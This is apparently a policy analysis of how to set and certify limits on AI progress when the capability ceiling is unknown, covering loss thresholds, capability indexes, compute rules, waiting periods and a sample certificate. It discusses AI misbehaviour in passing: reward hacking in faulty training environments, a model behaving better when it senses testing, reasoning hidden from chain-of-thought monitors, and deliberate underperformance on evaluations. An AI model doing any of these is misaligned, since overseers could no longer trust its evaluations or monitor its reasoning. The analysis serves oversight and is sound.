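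Mowshowitz describes METR's investigation inside Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors. METR found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it.

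METR's finding supports a near-term forecast only if we assume that no ceiling lies just beyond the present data. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly METR searched for them or what it would have counted as one.

The acceleration can also be interpreted in more than one way. Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, and found that this also matched the data quite well. Both interpretations include some acceleration, but they lead to different forecasts because a jump adds to the total only once.

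Google DeepMind has reported no such change. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes that inputs will keep growing and that new methods will arrive about as often as before, as in the first six years of the S-curve example. The News International reported that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

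Google's steady rate and Anthropic's doubled rate can both be accurate because the companies use different indexes. Naam also notes that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leaders.

The AI Futures Project makes the strongest assumption about ceilings. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports that every forecaster thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. The forecast requires every ceiling between present systems and the best human experts to be absent, or to give way to a new method within about a year, though progress could still level off beyond that point. The wide range of probabilities leaves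 room for some of these ceilings to hold.

This forecast gives a level and a date, so people will be able to check it. A miss would not prove there was a ceiling, partly because the forecast excludes the case of a substantial deliberate slowdown. If laboratories adopt Pachocki's limits, their loss curves could flatten well above any floor because the companies agreed to stop there.

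## Certifying progress when the ceiling is unknown

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models to support a proposed rule. Although nobody knows how low the loss can go, he wants developers to agree not to go below certain levels until they can monitor their models better. Limits like this, and certificates that a system has reached some level, usually take one of four forms.

| Form | Example | What the certifier must know | How a failure shows |
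|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the ceiling | "The model has made 80% of the possible progress" | The ceiling, or a bound on it | A later system passes the supposed ceiling; if the ceiling was set too high, nothing shows |
| Absolute threshold | "No model may have a loss below 0.70" | Why that level matters | Harm occurs, or another measure jumps, while every model obeys the limit |
| Gain over a baseline | "The model scores 5 points more than GPT-5" | Both scores under the same conditions, and the noise | The gain shrinks when somebody retests the baseline with current tools |
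| Rate of change | "The index may rise by at most 14 points a year" | The dates, all the models including unreleased ones, and a scale with equal steps | The verdict changes with the scale, the period or the choice of models |

### How each form goes wrong

When a certificate states progress as a share of the ceiling, later results are likely to expose a mistake only if the share is too high. Suppose a certifier assumes a floor of 0.65 for OpenAI's loss, which means that the company has made 69% of the possible progress since GPT-4. If the true floor is 0.50, a later model's loss may fall below 0.65 and expose the mistake. If the true floor is 0.72, the true share is 94%, but no later loss will contradict the certificate. Stating progress as a share works well when somebody has proved a bound, as with the tour of the world's towns.

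An absolute threshold can be used without knowing the ceiling, but the level it sets must be related to whatever people care about. If that relationship stops holding, models can become dangerous while staying on the permitted side of the threshold.

A gain over a baseline is the easiest to establish, but small gains add up. According to Epoch AI, eleven reasoning models set new records on the ECI between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and June 2026, none by more than 3.2 points. A rule that exempted any model within 4 points of the best existing one would have exempted all eleven, although together they raised the record by 19.8 points, from 142.7 to 162.5. Measuring every new model against the same fixed baseline avoids this problem.

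A rate limit does not require a known ceiling, but each unit on the scale must stand for the same amount of progress. Suppose a rule lets the METR time horizon of a developer's best model grow by up to 8 hours a year. A developer starting at one hour could increase its horizon ninefold in a year, while one starting at 16 hours could increase it only by half. Limiting the number of doublings would allow both the same proportional increase, but someone would have to justify counting every doubling as equal progress.

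Capability indexes do not remove this difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for putting models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming how capabilities change over time, but the size of each step on that scale still depends on the chosen curve, as Lewis objected. A regulator could refit the index with several curves, and again with only benchmarks older than the model, and act only on conclusions that hold in every fit.

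The measured rate also depends on the period chosen. The ECI rose at 23.5 points a year from the record set in March 2026 to the one set in April, and at 6.0 points a year from April's record to June's. A developer limited to 14 points a year would have exceeded the limit in the first period and met it in the second. Rates over such short periods are uncertain, because each score has a 90% interval about 5 or 6 points wide. From December 2024 to June 2026, the average was 13.4 points a year. A longer period gives a steadier rate, but the regulator learns of a real acceleration later.

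Leaving out unreleased models can also change estimates of acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on loss

Pachocki proposes absolute thresholds. Developers would commit to a first limit, based on loss "and other measurements", and stay above it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

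He prefers loss to benchmarks because it has stayed informative for longer. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely saturated by GPT-4. Loss may also give warning of abilities that nobody yet tests for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

He worries most that AI will speed up research on pretraining itself. OpenAI's models began solving major open problems in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76, and he thinks a similar burst of discoveries about training is conceivable as soon as 2027. He doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up. A limit on loss would apply whether people or machines made the discoveries.

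Pachocki expects small reductions in loss to matter more near the floor, so it is hard to decide how far apart the limits should be when the floor is unknown. To illustrate this, the table shows what share of the remaining removable loss each step of 0.03 takes away.

| Fall in loss | With a floor of 0.65 | With a floor of 0.50 | With a floor of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 to 0.73 | 27% | 12% | 4% |
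| 0.73 to 0.70 | 38% | 13% | 4% |
| 0.70 to 0.67 | 60% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.67 to 0.64 | Impossible | 18% | 4% |

If the floor on loss is zero, evenly spaced loss limits would divide progress into similar steps. If the floor is 0.65, the step from 0.70 to 0.67 would eliminate more than half of the loss that could still be removed, and developers might have a very different kind of model before the next review. A limit on how fast loss can fall has the same weakness, because it allows the same drop each year however close loss is to the floor.

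A limit below the floor would have no effect. If developers agreed on 0.60 and the floor was 0.65, every model would always stay within the limit, whatever it could do, and the record would look like perfect compliance.

These problems do not rule out a first limit. A limit of 0.70 would be only slightly below the loss of OpenAI's internal model, so developers would probably reach it. They could then study what models at that loss can do before choosing a second limit, which is safer than fixing a whole series in advance. If the loss stopped falling just above the first limit, they would need another measure to decide when to stop.

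### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan answered on 4 December. He agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A loss limit misses the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 127, 142.5 and 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. This does not depend on Anthropic's version of the index, since Epoch AI's public scores are similar, at 128.8 for GPT-4o, 142.7 for o1, 147.1 for o3 and 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

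Developers may also game a capped measure. 机器之心 lists several ways that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. It could change how quickly the learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or leave the test text in a format unfamiliar to the model. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a worse figure does the developer almost no harm. Kaplan argues that a capability index is harder to game, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and an auditor could more easily catch a lie.

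That contrast seems too strong, because index scores also depend on how the developer runs the tests. Claude Fable 5 scores 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 on Epoch AI's. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration, which may explain part of the difference. Fable 5 would have crossed a threshold of 165 on Anthropic's index but not on Epoch AI's. At 14 points a year, the gap equals about six months of progress. A developer near a threshold could choose a weaker test setup without selling a weaker product, so outsiders would need to run the tests or specify the setup.

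Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. A flaw in one of them can teach a model to raise its score instead of doing the task, and 机器之心 reports that some recent misbehaviour was linked to faulty environments. Developers could also move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the cap would not apply.

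As evidence, Kaplan gives scores from an automated audit of misaligned behaviour in four Claude models, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed. The effect of pretraining also cannot be separated from other differences among these four models, which all come from one company.

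Lorica points out another risk in Anthropic's reply. Laboratories could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train, and their losses might then drop suddenly when the limit was lifted.

### Kaplan's alternative and the replies

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, including how much people still take part. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with access to unreleased models, and he wants companies to wait before using a new model to develop its successor.

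Pachocki had already acknowledged this point about reinforcement learning. He listed as a challenge that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss, so he proposed other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan's figures therefore refute a limit on loss alone, which nobody had quite proposed, but they are still useful for showing how far apart two measures can be.

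The best argument for including loss is that, as it falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has found this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control the content of its chain of thought on request better than earlier models could. But he argues that developers can also strengthen the monitoring models as pretraining improves, and that holding back pretraining while reinforcement learning continues would be riskier. Neither company has shown whether monitors will improve as fast as models' ability to reason without writing it out.

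A note from METR on 5 December gives another reason to use more than one measure. OpenAI's loss began falling four to ten times as fast in 2026, depending on how METR fits the trend, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. In early 2026, a rate limit would therefore have triggered an alarm if applied to OpenAI's loss, but not if applied to either index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes go through less review than its reports.

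The simplest way to combine measures is to act when any one of them crosses its limit. GPT-4.5 would have crossed a loss limit of 0.89, and o3 would have crossed an AECI limit of 145. A developer who wanted to avoid review would have to disguise both results. Adding measures also produces more false alarms, because noise in any one of them can trigger a review. False alarms matter less if crossing a limit leads to closer testing rather than a ban.

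Lorica would give two things at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance: AI's share of the work of building new models, and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems. Both can be tracked without knowing the ceiling on capability. But developers hold most of the data on both, and there is no agreed scale for how well people monitor these systems.

### Rules based on computing power

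The European Union's AI Act sets an absolute threshold on an input, the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, which gives the developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. A developer can estimate the number of calculations before training starts, without knowing what the model will be able to do.

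The threshold assumes that computing power is a good guide to capability. Epoch AI explains that when lawmakers drafted the Act, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of the computing power used in training, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, on text that other models generate, and on *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. Regulators' counts often miss the computing power these methods use, although it can add a lot of capability. Caputo worried about this mismatch in early 2025.

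California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ calculations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that, including some that were the best available. Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ in a single training run, even with no limit on its research. The developer would still use large amounts of computing power for experiments and for creating training data. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵.

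A lower threshold would bring these models back under the rules, but as algorithms improved, equally capable models would eventually fall below that one too. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations today would need fewer than 10²⁵ in four years. This failure is easy to see because outsiders can compare the abilities of models above and below the threshold.

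### Rules that apply when nobody can rule out a danger

Company frameworks can tie safeguards directly to a model's abilities. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. Its policy required these for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having established that the model had the ability. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

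This reverses the burden of proof, so not knowing the model's ceiling leads to more protection. But the result still depends on the testers' effort, because a developer who tries less hard to draw out a dangerous ability will find it easier to conclude that the ability is absent. A missed danger may go unnoticed until somebody misuses the model, whereas a false alarm shows when, for example, the safeguards block biologists doing legitimate work.

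Anthropic's policy also has a rate threshold, for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The 2025 version defined this as two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, concludes from METR's investigation and the current policy that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already.

METR's interval for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, extends to both sides of a threshold of two, so nobody can use it to prove that the threshold has been crossed or to rule that out. The baseline also matters. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and if progress was already faster in that period than from 2018 to 2024, doubling it would take Anthropic further past the 2025 definition.

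### Waiting periods and limits on growth

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* summarizes the 30 November essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed delays. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

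A waiting period can be verified without knowing the ceiling or having a capability scale, because days are equal steps and anyone with access to the records can count them. However, a fixed wait covers more progress when progress is faster. At the ECI's long-run pace of 14 points a year, the best models gain about 3.5 points in 90 days. At 29 points a year, which dprkay gives as the recent trend in METR's chart of Anthropic's models, they gain about 7, so evaluators would have the same 90 days to understand twice as large a change.

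Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders saw neither the original start date nor the plan behind it, and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and the company decides which work qualifies. Evaluators inside the company could help, but Mowshowitz says the laboratories promised them full employee-like access and have not provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

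Even a delay that everyone can verify may achieve little. In its December response to Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the American government limit how fast capabilities grow and place evaluators inside companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At 14 points a year, the ECI would rise by 21 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between o1 and Claude Fable 5.

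The government would also have to choose a scale for capability, and would face all the difficulties of a rate limit. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has described a plan for using AI monitors to help keep people in control. The plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, but Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

A pause removes the need to choose a scale, because the permitted rate of progress is zero. It is the first of four options in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and would cover internal models as well as released ones. The government could order it with little preparation, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as an improvement and when to end the pause.

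### The cost of each mistake

A government that does not know the ceiling can err by relaxing oversight because it believes progress has stopped, or by holding back useful systems because nobody can show where their abilities end.

In December 2024, amid reports of disappointing pretraining runs, an official could easily have inferred a ceiling from a missing release. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes how Anthropic promised a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and then removed the release date from its website. But the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that the company, instead of selling it, had used it to produce training data and rewards for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that is correct, Anthropic withheld the model for business reasons, and the missing release was not evidence of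 a ceiling.

If oversight is too weak, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision, such as patients at a hospital whose computers an attacker disables. The developer keeps the revenue and may pay for only part of the damage.

If the controls are too strict, users lose the benefits of a better system, such as earlier medical discoveries, and network defenders wait longer for better tools. Developers lose sales and possibly their lead. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

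The United States might also lose part of its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow American ones. They learn from American models' outputs and from methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back their releases, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or widen. Restricting computing power or the use of AI in research would shrink the lead more, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

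Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. The required lead needs a number, just as a capability limit does, because without one no result would satisfy the condition and it could postpone action forever.

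We can compare the costs of delaying a safe model and releasing a dangerous one without knowing the ceiling. Suppose that holding back a model for 90 days costs $1 billion, and that releasing it without safeguards would cause $100 billion of harm if it had a dangerous ability. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of that ability is above 1%. If the developer had to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it would save money on average by releasing the model at any chance below 10%. This calculation leaves out a great deal, but it shows how strong the evidence has to be and why a developer's own standard may be too low for everyone else.

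Liability can narrow that difference. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Liability works less well for a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

There is also a case for caution when a dangerous ability is plausible and the delay is short, because a delay can end but some harms cannot be undone. The case is weaker for repeated delays with no end date. The harm they cause keeps growing, and the people affected, such as patients who need a treatment, may not be able to wait.

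### A model certificate

The certificate below covers an invented model, M-2, and compares it with its predecessor, M-1. It contains two separate claims, one about improvement and one about a dangerous ability. The index scores are the ones Epoch AI gives for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which keeps the intervals realistic, and everything else is made up.

| Item | Improvement | Breaking into company networks |
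|---|---|---|
| Claim | M-2 is more capable than M-1 on this index | M-2 failed every attempt in this test |
| Measure | ECI | Full control of a simulated network, starting from an ordinary employee's account |
| Baseline | M-1: 150.0 (90% interval 148.0 to 152.7) | A human expert broke into all 20 networks, which shows that the task is possible |
| Result | M-2: 161.6 (90% interval 158.9 to 164.7) | No successes on 20 separately designed networks, with 15 attempts at each |
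| Interval | Gain of 11.6 points, 90% interval 7.8 to 15.3 | Success on at most 14% of such networks within 15 attempts, with 95% confidence |
| Elicitation effort | The same agent program and token budget for both models | 50 million tokens per attempt; two engineers spent four weeks improving the agent program; further training on hacking tasks |
| Evidence from easier tasks | None needed | M-2 completed 12 of 32 steps on average, and 11 with a budget of 10 million tokens |
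| Conditions | Saved version M-2-1107; benchmark questions kept out of training as far as the developer can tell | The same version after the further training; safeguards off; no defenders; no human help |
| Ceiling | Not estimated, so no share of possible progress | Not estimated, so no claim that M-2 can never succeed |
| Date of issue | 7 December 2026 | 7 December 2026 |
| Expiry date | 7 December 2027 | 7 March 2027 |
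| Events that void it | Leaked test questions; a revision of the index that moves either score by more than 2 points | Any success by anyone; a new version of M-2; a better agent program; a halving of token prices; signs that M-2 underperformed deliberately |

The interval for the gain combines the uncertainty in both scores. M-2's score is 2.7 points above the lower end of its interval, and M-1's is 2.7 points below the upper end of its interval. If the errors are independent, the lower end of the interval for the gain is 11.6 − √(2.7² + 2.7²), or about 7.8. Errors on a shared set of benchmarks probably aren't fully independent, so Epoch AI could get a better interval by calculating it directly for the difference.

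The two real models came out eight months apart, so the gain is equivalent to 17.5 points a year, with an interval of about 12 to 23. That interval includes the long-run trend of 14, so the certificate does not show that progress has accelerated.

For the hacking test, the certifier counted each network as one trial, since repeated attempts on the same network may not be independent. With no successes in 20 trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 14%. This limit applies to the claim only if the 20 networks are typical of the ones the claim covers.

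A limit of 14% is too weak to justify removing safeguards, so M-2's developer should keep them. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 different networks. AISI spent five months building a single hard network, so for now certification has to rely heavily on the evidence from easier steps and on a short expiry date.
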